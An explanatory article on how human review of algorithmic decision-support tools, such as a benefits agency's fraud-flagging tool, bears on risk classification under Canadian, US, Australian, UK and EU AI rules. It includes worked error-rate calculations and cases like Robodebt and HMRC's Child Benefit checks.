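# How Human Oversight and Staff Reliance Affect the Risk Classification of AI in Public Agencies

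## Risk tiers, decision-support tools and human review

A risk tier is the class that a rule or an assessment assigns to an AI system, and it determines which safeguards the system must meet. Governments use tiers because the software that public agencies run varies widely in how much harm it can do. A program that sorts incoming mail needs less testing and paperwork than one that helps decide who keeps a disability benefit. The tier depends largely on what data the system uses, whom the decision affects and how badly a mistake would hurt them. How heavily staff rely on the system and how many of its mistakes human reviewers catch become clear only once it is in use, and it is not obvious how much either should count toward the tier.

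### What a tier triggers

Before a Canadian federal department automates all or part of an administrative decision, its staff complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that assigns one of four impact levels, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact). The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out the duties for each level. In the 2023 text, which the Secretariat has since amended, Level I adds very little to the testing, monitoring and recourse that every system needs. It does not require expert review, advance notice to clients, staff training or higher-level approval.

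At Level IV, the department must have at least two experts review the system or publish its specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. It must tell clients in plain language that it uses automation and explain any denial of benefits to them. Staff need recurring training, with a check that they completed it, and the Treasury Board has to approve the system. A human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, while the system may decide alone at Levels I and II.

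The US federal government instead divides uses of AI into two categories, "high-impact" and all others, under memorandum M-25-21 (2025) from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). For a high-impact use, the agency must run tests before deployment, write an impact assessment, have someone outside the development team review it, and get an official to accept the risk in writing. After launch, the agency must monitor the AI, train its operators and maintain human oversight. It must also give the people affected access to a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the AI function unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

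So a good deal of money and delay depends on the rating, and agencies may reach it quickly. New South Wales gives its departments a spreadsheet that cuts an assessment from days to under half an hour, according to the iTnews article *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*. A public chatbot that collects sensitive personal information is automatically classed as high-risk there, so it requires a privacy impact assessment, a cyber security review, legal scrutiny, and a submission to the state's AI Review Committee.

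### Decision support and full automation

A decision-support tool gives an official a score, flag, summary, draft or recommendation, and the official formally decides. A fully automated system makes the decision about the person on its own. Decision-support tools dominate where the stakes are high. University of Michigan scholar Ben Green (2022) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that criminal courts and child welfare agencies typically already leave the final decision to a person.

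Canada applies the same directive to systems that make decisions and systems that support them. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls decision support "partial automation" and uses the term broadly. A process is partially automated if an officer reads a machine-written summary of a client's file before ruling on eligibility, or sees an estimate of the probability of fraud or a recommendation to approve or deny a benefit. A program that only applies an age limit from the regulations is not covered, because it doesn't replace anyone's judgment.

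Whether a tool supports a decision or automates it depends in practice on what the human does. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats a decision as solely automated when no human has meaningful involvement in it. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO expects the human to understand the system's limits, weigh the relevant facts, and have the authority to change the outcome before it reaches the person affected. For example, it counts as a human decision when a manager gets an alert from a clocking-in system, looks at the data, and then decides whether to warn an employee about lateness. If staff only make occasional spot checks, the decisions nobody checked are still solely automated.

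The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, is more suspicious of tools that only recommend. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it advises that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were running by itself. One of its cases is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that prioritised volume over accuracy.

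### A benefits agency and its fraud tool

A hypothetical agency that pays housing benefit can help distinguish the terms. Each night, its fraud tool scores the open claims and flags those above a threshold. In the morning, a caseworker opens each flagged claim and sees the score with a few lines on what raised it. If the caseworker clears the flag, payment continues. If the caseworker confirms it, the claim goes to investigators and the agency suspends payment until they finish.

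Review means that a caseworker examines a flag before anything happens to the claim. Clearing the flag is an override because it departs from the tool's recommendation. A flag is right if the claim warrants an investigation, even if investigators find no fraud. Many overrides will spare an honest household an investigation, but an override is wrong if the claim did warrant one. The caseworkers' correction rate on flags is the share of wrong flags that they clear. Human oversight is broader and covers everything people do to check, correct or stop the system. It includes the caseworkers' reviews, a supervisor's monthly sampling of those reviews, and a manager's authority to switch the tool off.

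Caseworkers see only the claims the tool flags. If it misses a fraudulent claim, no caseworker opens the file, and the tool's output is in effect the final decision.

Existing rules would cover a tool like this. The Government of Canada lists launching an investigation into a person's conduct as an example of an administrative decision. OMB presumes that AI used to detect fraudulent use of government services is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the agency's action, meaning that the output actually supplies the justification.

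### Reliance by the official, by the agency and by the claimant

A caseworker who confirms a flag because the tool raised it is relying on that one output. This reliance may last two minutes, and it varies by caseworker and by file. It is often sensible if the tool identifies suspicious claims better than the caseworker could. It becomes a problem when the caseworker follows a flag despite clear evidence against it in the file, which is one form of automation bias.

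Institutional reliance is the agency's dependence on the tool, and it usually takes longer to develop. For example, an agency that once had a small team selecting claims for investigation by hand might disband the team, leave caseworker posts unfilled because the tool has reduced the number of claims to review, and let the old selection manual go out of date. The agency could then not easily work without the tool, even if every caseworker read every file carefully. Conversely, in the first week of a pilot, caseworkers might accept every flag without checking it, while the agency could still easily drop the tool the next day.

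The claimant depends on the decision but may never have heard of the tool. As the ICO notes, the amount of a benefit can affect someone's livelihood or their ability to buy or rent a home. A household with savings can get through a six-week suspension that would get a household without savings evicted. The caseworker's diligence and the agency's staffing affect how likely a household is to lose the money by mistake, but not how much it needs the money.

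Rules tend to use different instruments for an official's reliance on a system, the agency's reliance on it and the claimant's stake in the decision. In Canada, training requirements address the official's reliance, and the duty to plan for a system outage addresses the agency's. The claimant's stake is part of the impact level, which according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat varies with how long a decision lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) covers both kinds of reliance under one heading, with advice on switching a system off, planning for business continuity and discouraging overreliance on outputs. The pairing is understandable, but the two kinds of reliance need different remedies. An on-screen reminder to read the file may make a caseworker more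 careful, but it will not bring back a team that the agency has dissolved.

### Risk before and after safeguards

Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards are counted, and residual risk is what remains after them. For the benefits agency, inherent risk includes the harm to every honest household that would lose its payments if all flags went straight to the investigators. Residual risk includes the harm to those that still lose their payments after caseworkers review the flags. The difference is the protection that review provides, and calculating it requires figures for error rates and harm.

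The Digital Transformation Agency defines inherent risk a little differently, as the level of risk when "only existing baseline or standard controls are in place". This is practical, since no agency operates without any controls, but assessors could disagree about whether caseworkers count as a baseline control. One assessor could reasonably count them because they were there before the tool, and the "inherent" rating would then already include a credit for review. Another, who sees checking flags as a new task that nobody has yet performed, would not count them and would rate the same tool higher. Under the guidance, assessors should choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree, and should write down their key assumptions. This helps as long as they recognise that counting caseworkers as a baseline control is an assumption.

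### The circle between tier and oversight

Oversight duties usually increase with the risk tier. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) states that high-risk processing needs more formal and robust oversight, while lower-risk processing may justify lighter oversight. OMB's duties for high-impact AI and Canada's requirement for a human decision-maker at Levels III and IV follow the same pattern.

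An agency whose staff check every output can fairly argue that its tool is less dangerous than one that acts alone, and agencies do argue this. Green cites the child welfare department in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to help screen reports of neglect and abuse. The department maintained that the tool had few if any unintended adverse effects because its workers were willing to use their own discretion. An evaluation gave this some support, finding that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. But after surveying 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Green concluded that most of the research points against the assumption behind them, and that the promise of a human check makes people comfortable with tools they ought to question. The EDPS says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the organisation should not put it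 into production until it has dealt with the risks.

Together, the two lines of reasoning are circular, because an agency can get a low tier by relying on human review and then have no obligation to keep that review working. Suppose the benefits agency rates its fraud tool at the design stage. The project team writes that a trained caseworker will review each flag, concludes that wrongful suspensions will be rare, and assigns a low tier. That tier does not require the agency to train the caseworkers, give them enough time, or measure what they catch. Two years later, claims have risen, and a caseworker has ninety seconds for each flag and approves most of them, though nobody has broken a rule.

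The Australian procedure allows a version of this, because an agency can skip the full assessment if the assessing officer finds every risk low and the approving officer agrees. The full assessment contains the Digital Transformation Agency's guidance on overreliance, operator training, and whether operators can tell when to disregard or reverse an output. An agency that rated its risks low because it trusted its reviewers can therefore skip the questions that would test whether that trust is justified.

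The same problem would be starker in Canada. If credit for the caseworkers moved a system from Level III down to Level II, the 2023 directive would no longer require a human to make the final decision, and the department could remove the caseworkers whose presence had justified the lower level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat partly prevents this. Only a new assessment can change a system's level, so carrying out the required safeguards does not, and the scoring gives limited credit for mitigation. The timing of assessments is still a weakness, because departments complete the first at the start of design and the second before the system goes into production. No caseworker has reviewed a live case by then, so both assessments can record only how review is planned. The later scheduled updates can draw on what reviewers actually did.

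A tiering rule that gave no credit for human review would avoid the circularity, but an agency that pays for careful review would then sit in the same tier as one that rubber-stamps, and would have less reason to keep paying. The rule could instead credit the review an agency promises, or give credit only after the agency has shown that its reviewers catch errors. This last option is close to the condition Green would set for adopting a tool at all.

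## How review and dependence change expected harm

Caseworkers at the benefits agency clear some of the tool's wrong flags, and they also clear some of the right ones. How much credit their work deserves in the risk tier depends on the balance between the two. Suppose the tool raises N flags in a year and a share e of them are wrong. Caseworkers clear a share c of the wrong flags (the correction rate) and a share v of the right ones (the wrong-override rate). The errors left at the end are the wrong flags that nobody cleared and the right flags that somebody did:

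final errors = N[e(1 − c) + (1 − e)v]

These two errors do different damage. An uncorrected flag stops the payments of a household that should never have been under investigation. A wrong override lets a suspect claim run on, at a cost to public funds and sometimes to the claimant, who may have to repay a larger sum later. If h₁ is the average harm of an uncorrected flag and h₂ the average harm of a wrong override, then:

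expected harm = N[e(1 − c)h₁ + (1 − e)v·h₂]

### The steps in a correction

To correct a wrong flag, a caseworker has to examine the claim independently of the tool, notice the error, and act on it. The correction rate is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each conditional on the previous step. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, has a similar list of what error detection depends on: how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work.

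Suppose a system flags 100,000 claims (N) and 5% of the flags are wrong (e), so 5,000 are wrong and 95,000 are right. Suppose also that caseworkers wrongly override 1% of the correct flags (v). In a careful office, caseworkers examine 90% of claims independently, notice 70% of the errors in them, and act on 90% of the errors they notice. The share of wrong flags they correct (c) is therefore 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.567, which is lower than any of the three rates. This leaves 2,165 wrong flags uncorrected and adds 950 wrong overrides. In a hurried office, where the three rates are 20%, 50% and 60%, c is only 0.06, and 4,700 wrong flags remain uncorrected.

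| Case | c | Uncorrected flags | Wrong overrides | Total | Total with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful office, e = 5% | 0.567 | 2,165 | 950 | 3,115 | 5,000 |
| Hurried office, e = 5% | 0.06 | 4,700 | 950 | 5,650 | 5,000 |
| Careful office, e = 1% | 0.567 | 433 | 990 | 1,423 | 1,000 |

Because the factors multiply, it matters which one an agency improves. Training that raises the hurried office's noticing rate from 0.5 to 0.7 would raise c to only 0.084, while giving staff time to examine 90% of claims would raise it to 0.27.

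In a 2024 pilot, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, matched Child Benefit records against travel data to find claimants who might have moved abroad. Experienced staff then checked payroll records for signs of a current UK job. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2026) reports that this check removed 12% of the matches before anyone's payments stopped. For the 2025 rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff and decided the check was too complicated for them. It moved the check to the end of the enquiry, after payments had been suspended, so the check could no longer prevent wrongful suspensions. *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (Dunton, 2026) reports that more than 8,000 eligible claimants lost payments without warning. HMRC confirmed 38% of investigated matches as ineligible in the rollout, against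 54% in the pilot. The National Audit Office warns that the two figures are hard to compare, and HMRC attributes the gap to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone.

The last factor can be low even when staff are alert. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a caseworker who has a limited number of overrides and saves them for the cases where they will do most good. Such a caseworker may knowingly let a wrong recommendation stand. The researchers also compared records from homelessness services in St. Louis with a baseline rule they had reconstructed. Departures from the rule rose when housing places opened up and fell when places were scarce. This pattern fits the model, though the researchers call the comparison descriptive.

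### When review adds more errors than it removes

Without review, all Ne wrong flags go through. Review removes Nec of them and adds N(1 − e)v new errors, so it breaks even when:

ec = (1 − e)v

The hurried office adds more errors than it removes, correcting 300 flags and wrongly clearing 950. This probably overstates its errors a little, since caseworkers who open a fifth of the files have fewer chances to clear a sound flag. If they make wrong overrides only in files they examine, and at the same rate as the careful office, v drops to about 0.22% and the total to about 4,900, which is still hardly better than having no caseworkers.

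The careful office can also fail the test if the tool improves. With e at 1% and the same caseworkers, 433 uncorrected flags and 990 wrong overrides make 1,423 errors, compared with 1,000 with no review. For these values of c and v, the break-even error rate is about 1.7%.

This matters for tiering because definitions of effective oversight depend on results. The EDPS counts human involvement as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) requires it to reliably reduce the risks of using the system. Neither standard is the same as reducing the number of errors. If h₁ is the harm from a wrongful suspension and h₂ the harm from a wrongly cleared flag, review breaks even when ec·h₁ = (1 − e)v·h₂. At a 1% error rate the careful office makes 567 corrections and 990 wrong overrides, so review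 still reduces harm if a wrongful suspension is more than about 1.75 times as bad as a wrongly cleared flag. If it is five times as bad, and a wrongly cleared flag counts as one unit of harm, review cuts the total from 5,000 units to 3,155, even though it raises the number of mistakes. Most people would consider an eviction much worse than a delayed investigation, but an agency has to state some ratio before it can say that its reviewers help.

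### Why corrections and wrong overrides rise together

Signal detection theory, a standard model of judgement under uncertainty, explains why it is difficult for an agency to raise c without changing v. A caseworker reading a file forms an impression of how wrong the flag looks, and clears the flag when that impression passes a threshold. Wrong flags look worse on average, but some right flags look worse than some wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of wrong and right flags, in standard deviations. It measures how well the caseworker can tell the two kinds of flag apart, whatever the threshold.

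Reviewers who lower their threshold for rejecting a flag catch more wrong flags but also reject more correct ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with a test of memory for faces. One person recognises 84% of the faces shown earlier and wrongly recognises 16% of the new ones. For another person, the figures are 98% and 50%. Both are equally good at telling old faces from new, with a sensitivity of 2, but the second is readier to say yes.

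The same arithmetic applies to the careful office, if its c and v come from a single judgement of this kind. Sensitivity is z(c) − z(v), where z converts a rate into standard deviations, and here it is about 2.5. Suppose a manager tells staff to be more suspicious of the tool, and they lower their threshold for overriding it until they catch 80% of wrong flags. With the same sensitivity, v rises from 1% to about 4.9%. The office then has 1,000 uncorrected flags and roughly 4,670 wrong overrides, more errors than with no review. If the agency instead raised sensitivity to 3, perhaps by giving caseworkers better records to check against, they could catch 75% of wrong flags with v still at 1%, for a total of 2,200 errors.

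A target for c alone therefore pushes staff toward the easier of these two routes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that exams of how well people work with AI reward suspicion if they score only the errors people catch. Total accuracy is no safer as a measure. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that people given AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often even when their overall accuracy rose.

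*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how the best threshold depends on sensitivity, how common errors are, and how harmful each mistake is relative to the other. The figure of 1,423 errors for the improved tool is based on caseworkers keeping their old threshold after e fell to 1%. If they demanded stronger evidence before clearing a flag, and the two mistakes were equally harmful, the best they could do is a c of about 0.28 and a v of about 0.1%. That would leave about 820 errors, fewer than the 1,000 with no review, even though their correction rate would have halved.

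People seem to shift their thresholds in this direction, at least in visual search. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people looked for targets such as weapons in simulated baggage. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift was larger when they got feedback after every trial. Caseworkers may never learn how a cleared claim turned out, and in some sorting tasks without feedback the effect reverses, so that people start to see examples where there are none as real ones become rarer. It is therefore hard to predict which way caseworkers' thresholds will shift as their tool improves. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a rival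 explanation for the misses. If they are right, the problem lies in the first factor of c, because the reviewer has stopped examining the case.

### What an average correction rate hides

The formula treats every wrong flag as equally likely to get past the caseworker, but a claim that the tool gets wrong may well be hard for the caseworker too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) is about AI systems that build and check software, but its algebra also applies here. The chance that the tool makes an error and the caseworker misses it is the average error rate times the average miss rate, plus the covariance between the two rates, which is positive when the same claims are hard for both.

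The gap between the predicted and actual number of uncorrected errors can be large. Suppose that one in ten of 100,000 flags concerns a tangled claim, such as a shared tenancy with irregular income. The tool is wrong on 32% of the tangled claims and 2% of the simple ones, an average of 5%. Caseworkers would miss an error in 82% of tangled claims and 39% of simple ones, an average of 43.3%, just as in the careful office. Multiplying the averages predicts 2,165 uncorrected flags, but the actual number is 3,326, made up of 2,624 tangled claims and 702 simple ones. Caseworkers therefore correct 33% of the tool's mistakes, not the 57% that the average suggests. An agency could easily overestimate the correction rate in this way if it tested its caseworkers on planted mistakes spread evenly across all claims.

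A reviewer who has not seen the tool's answer can still make the same errors as the tool. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used ten existing datasets to simulate a procedure in which a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled disagreements between the AI and a first person. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but went against it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. Showing the answer first can make this worse because, as Ghanem notes, a person who reads it before forming a view no longer errs independently of the tool. The official may then mistake agreement with the tool for independent confirmation, an error that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls correlation neglect. Having another AI model check the file may not solve the problem, since *Great Models Think Alike and this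 Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

An average can also hide who is most affected by errors. Suppose 10,000 of the flags fall on self-employed claimants. The tool is wrong on 14% of them, and caseworkers, who have no payslips to check, correct a fifth of those mistakes. For the other 90,000 flags, the error rate is 4% and the correction rate is 71%. The totals match the careful office's to within one case, yet a flagged self-employed claimant has an 11% chance of a wrongful suspension, compared with about 1% for everyone else flagged. HMRC's check had this gap because the payroll system does not cover the self-employed. Its travel data was also wrong for people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic and over the land border. They appeared never to have returned.

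Finally, N counts only flagged claims, the only ones caseworkers see. If the tool misses 3,000 claims that warranted an investigation, the agency must add 3,000 errors to the total, however good its review is. A missed overpayment can continue for years, because HMRC may have no contact with a family between a claim for a newborn and the child's sixteenth birthday. Having staff check unflagged files as well would help less than it seems. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best strategy for a person working with an alert system is to use two thresholds, requiring more evidence when the system has not raised an alert. A reviewer who follows this strategy will therefore let through some of the claims the tool missed.

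### Dependence as a separate term

Everything so far concerns scattered errors, one claim at a time. Institutional reliance adds harm of a different shape, and it needs its own term:

dependence harm = (chance of a common fault × cases it reaches × harm per case) + (chance of an outage × cases left unhandled × harm per case)

A common fault is a single mistake that repeats in every case it affects. HMRC's pilot looked for absences over the previous 12 months, but the rollout used five years of travel data, a change nobody had planned. HMRC noticed it only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claims that matched looked the same as before. The annual average is a poor guide to such faults. If a fault has a one-in-twenty chance each year of wrongly flagging 20,000 claims, it adds 1,000 wrong flags to the expected yearly figure. In most years it adds none, but in a year when it occurs,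 it adds four times as many as the tool's ordinary errors.

The usual c may not hold in that year. If the fault is in a record that caseworkers also rely on, they will correct almost nothing. If the fault is visible, they will have thousands of extra flags to clear. The more of its claims an agency runs through one tool, the further a fault spreads, and an agency that no longer selects any claims by hand has nothing to compare the tool's output with. Limiting the number of cases limits that spread, even if it doesn't raise c. When HMRC restarted in March 2026, it capped new enquiries at 50 a week so that a new mistake could reach only a few households before someone spotted it.

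The harm from an outage depends on what the agency can still do by hand. At about 400 flags per working day, an outage of ten working days leaves 4,000 claims unselected. A team that can pick out 300 a day manually would reduce that to 1,000. If the agency has disbanded the team, all 4,000 go unexamined, and the careful office's high correction rate does not reduce that number. If the tool approved payments instead of flagging them, the same outage would leave claimants without money.

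The two terms are separate but related. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of automation erodes the skills people need to review its output and to take over when it fails. Growing dependence could therefore lower c and increase the harm from an outage, and an assessment should count both effects.

### When a change in the correction rate should move the tier

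If c falls and nothing else changes, expected harm rises by N × e × h₁ times the size of the drop. A drop of five percentage points at the benefits agency means 250 more wrongful suspensions a year. At a small grants office with 2,000 recommendations and a 1% error rate, it means one more mistake. The drop could justify a higher tier at the benefits agency, while a supervisor would handle it at the grants office.

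Whether a change in c moves a tool to a different tier also depends on how close the tool is to the boundary. Suppose a rule puts a tool in the higher tier once it causes more than 2,500 wrongful suspensions a year. The careful office's tool, which causes 2,165, would move into that tier if c fell from 0.567 to just under 0.5. The hurried office could nearly triple its c, from 0.06 to 0.16, and its tool would still be well above the threshold at 4,200.

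An estimate of c based on 100 wrong flags has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so a fall from 0.57 to 0.50 could be chance and is too uncertain to act on. A real fall can also have a harmless cause, such as caseworkers raising their threshold because the tool has become more accurate. An agency should check v and e before it concludes from a lower c that review has got worse.

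A small fall in the average deserves more weight if it comes entirely from one group of claimants, or if the agency has removed a step from the process. HMRC's decision to move the check was enough to show that review had weakened, without a statistical estimate. The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC reassess the risks whenever it lacks the staff to run an intervention as planned. Where most of the expected harm comes from a common fault or an outage, c should have almost no effect on the tier. Better case-by-case review would leave that harm almost unchanged, and the agency would reduce it more by limiting how many cases the tool handles or by maintaining a manual process.

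## EU classification by intended purpose

The correction rate does not affect a system's risk tier under EU law. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes a system as high-risk because of its intended purpose. High-risk systems must meet requirements on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. Some of these duties fall on the provider and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the provider as the body that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An agency that buys a fraud tool is therefore a deployer, while one that builds its own is both provider and deployer.

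### The uses in Annex III

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, sets out two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first applies to certain regulated products and their safety components. The second, in Article 6(2), applies to every system referred to in Annex III and matters far more to most public agencies. The annex lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The list is exhaustive, so a tool with no listed use falls outside the annex, however heavily an agency depends on it.

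For a benefits agency, the relevant entry is point 5(a), which covers AI that public authorities, or firms acting on their behalf, use to assess eligibility for essential public assistance or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. The fullest guide to these entries is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which is non-binding and has dozens of worked examples. The Commission counts housing benefit as essential assistance but leaves out tax remission, which is not a benefit as such.

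A system's purpose is the use its provider intends, as shown in the instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not prevent a high-risk classification if the provider's own examples promote those uses. If a provider presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the assistant as high-risk. This could affect many of the writing and search assistants that agencies buy.

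The software must also meet the Act's definition of AI, which requires that it infer from its inputs how to produce an output. Some automated decision-making does not meet that definition. A scheme like Robodebt might fall outside the list, despite the harm it did, if it only made a fixed comparison between two sets of records.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". That looks like an invitation to argue about how much officials rely on the output, but the exemption is narrower. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

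- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of human work that is already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

There is no separate test of how risky the system is, but the European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly and in light of the Act's phrase about materially influencing decisions. According to one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes that precede its articles), a system does not materially influence a decision if it has no impact on its substance, and therefore on its outcome.

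The Commission's example of a narrow procedural task is software that scans visa files, turns the scans into searchable text, sorts the items into fixed folders such as "identity documents" or "travel itinerary", and marks exact duplicates. The software would lose the exemption if it hid documents, ranked them on their merits, labelled them more or less useful, or suggested a next step or a view of the applicant's credibility. An officer can still reach the same decision when the papers are only sorted, but might decide differently after leaving those labelled "less useful" until last or never opening them.

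Improving finished work means refining it without changing the result. A tool may flag contradictions in a completed decision or convert the text into an accessible format, but offering a substantially different solution goes beyond improvement.

Software that looks for patterns is allowed to do more. It can compare completed eligibility checks with earlier ones and show where an official departed from the usual practice, and a reviewer may then change the decision. In paragraph 102 of the draft, the Commission says that "proper" review has to be meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer must consider what went into the original assessment as well as the software's result, and the software must give information about a discrepancy, not just flag it. This is the only condition in Article 6(3) that mentions the quality of review, and it still depends on what the provider intends to happen.

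A preparatory task comes before the assessment begins. The European Commission treats a tool as preparatory if it gives an official deciding a public-benefits claim the relevant legal provisions, information on jurisdiction and any internal guidelines, because the tool does not analyse the claim itself. Under paragraph 108, a tool that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case plays a decisive role, so it is not preparatory. That excludes most tools that give officials a score or a flag. The Commission infers a tool's influence from the kind of output it produces, so a recommendation that officials reject half the time counts the same as one they always accept.

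Providers cannot avoid the category by splitting a system up. Suppose the supplier of the benefits agency's fraud tool sold it as three products, one to read tenancy documents, one to calculate a score and one to sort the caseworker's queue. Under paragraph 75, they would count as a single system if their joint output materially influenced individual decisions, and the document reader would lose any exemption it might have had alone. The same rule applies to AI agents that work together. A procedural or preparatory component stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into anything that materially influences an individual case.

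### Profiling

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The European Commission does not consider a customs tool that rates consignments by their route and contents to be profiling, because it evaluates goods. Profiling does not make a system high-risk under Article 6(2) if the system has no listed use.

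The people profiled can be staff. In one of the Commission's examples, software that checks hiring decisions for inconsistencies loses its exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. An AI system that an agency used to identify caseworkers who accept flags without checking them could lose its exemption for the same reason.

### What human involvement can show

The European Commission reasons in paragraph 70 of the draft that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose, and so does not affect whether Article 6(2) covers it. Article 14 requires human oversight for systems that are already high-risk. Under a recital published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these oversight measures should, where appropriate, ensure that the system has built-in limits it cannot override and responds to its human operator.

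Under paragraph 71, the type and degree of human involvement may help a provider show that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or meant to improve finished work. But the provider cannot get the exemption simply by requiring a human to take part.

Some of the Commission's examples do not fit this well. It exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits, partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It also exempts a chatbot that answers factual questions about an applicant, such as their age, partly for a similar reason. Yet a chatbot that answers legal questions about an individual's application is high-risk, although the case handler remains responsible for the decision.

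Classifying the chatbots differently is defensible, since advising on entitlement takes judgement and looking up an age does not. The medical summary tool's exemption is harder to justify. Choosing what to leave out of a long report means judging what matters, which is close to labelling visa documents "less useful". The tool seems to be exempt largely because of the instruction to review the reports.

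Suppose such a tool handles 10,000 applications and leaves out something important in 2% of them (200), and that case handlers always notice the omission if they read the full report. In an office where they read 90% of the reports, 20 omissions get through. In an office where they read only 20%, 160 get through. The tool is exempt in both offices because the exemption depends on the instruction, not on whether anyone follows it.

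It is unclear whether the exemption still applies once case handlers stop reading. A deployer takes on a provider's obligations if it modifies the intended purpose of an exempt system so that the system becomes high-risk. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the "conditions of use", so an agency that drops the reading step has arguably changed the purpose. The agency could argue that it has misused the tool without changing its purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when a deployer becomes a provider, which may settle the question.

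### Classifying the fraud flag

The hypothetical benefits agency's tool is easy to classify because the European Commission describes a nearly identical one. In its example, a system checks applications for benefits such as sickness pay and flags those with irregularities or signs of fraud. A case handler then assesses whether the flagged claim is fraudulent. The system is high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

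The agency's tool scores claims already in payment, whereas the example concerns applications. This should not affect the classification, because point 5(a) also covers reducing and revoking benefits, and the Commission accepts that an evaluation of eligibility can follow a preliminary decision to pay.

The exemption does not apply either. A fraud score is a value judgement about the claim, so producing it is not a narrow procedural task. The tool assesses each claim afresh rather than refining a caseworker's finished work or comparing past decisions. It evaluates the individual case, so its work is not preparatory. Even if it met one of these conditions, it would not be exempt, because using personal data to predict whether someone's claim is suspect is profiling.

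The AI system therefore has the same risk class in the careful office and the hurried office. It would also have that class in an office that sent every flag straight to investigators.

### Human override in Article 7(2)

The European Commission does consider human control when deciding whether to add a new use to Annex III. It reviews the list every year and can add a use if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already there. Article 7(2) gives the criteria for judging that risk. Point (d), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers how autonomously the system acts and "the possibility for a human to override" potentially harmful outputs. Other criteria include how widely people use the system or are likely to use it, and whether it has already caused harm.

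Point (d) refers to the possibility of a human override. Caseworkers in the hurried office can clear any flag, but they correct 6% of the wrong ones. If the Commission considered only whether an override was possible, it would reach the same answer for the hurried office as for the careful one. It could also consider how often people catch errors, perhaps as evidence of harm already done, but point (d) does not clearly require this.

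The criterion on extent of use comes closest to institutional reliance, but how widely a tool is used can differ from how much an agency depends on it. A thousand offices might use a translation tool that any of them could stop using immediately. An agency might also be unable to pay claims without a tool that no other agency has bought.

There is still good reason to consider override at this level rather than in each classification. The Commission can examine a type of use once for the whole EU, with evidence from many agencies, whereas a provider that assesses its own product has an interest in the outcome.

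### The case for ignoring review

A tool's class depends on its intended purpose, so it is the same in every member state, and a supplier that sells one tool to forty municipalities needs to classify it only once. If the class depended on how often staff corrected the tool, the same tool could be high-risk in one municipality and exempt in another, and its class could change when a good supervisor left.

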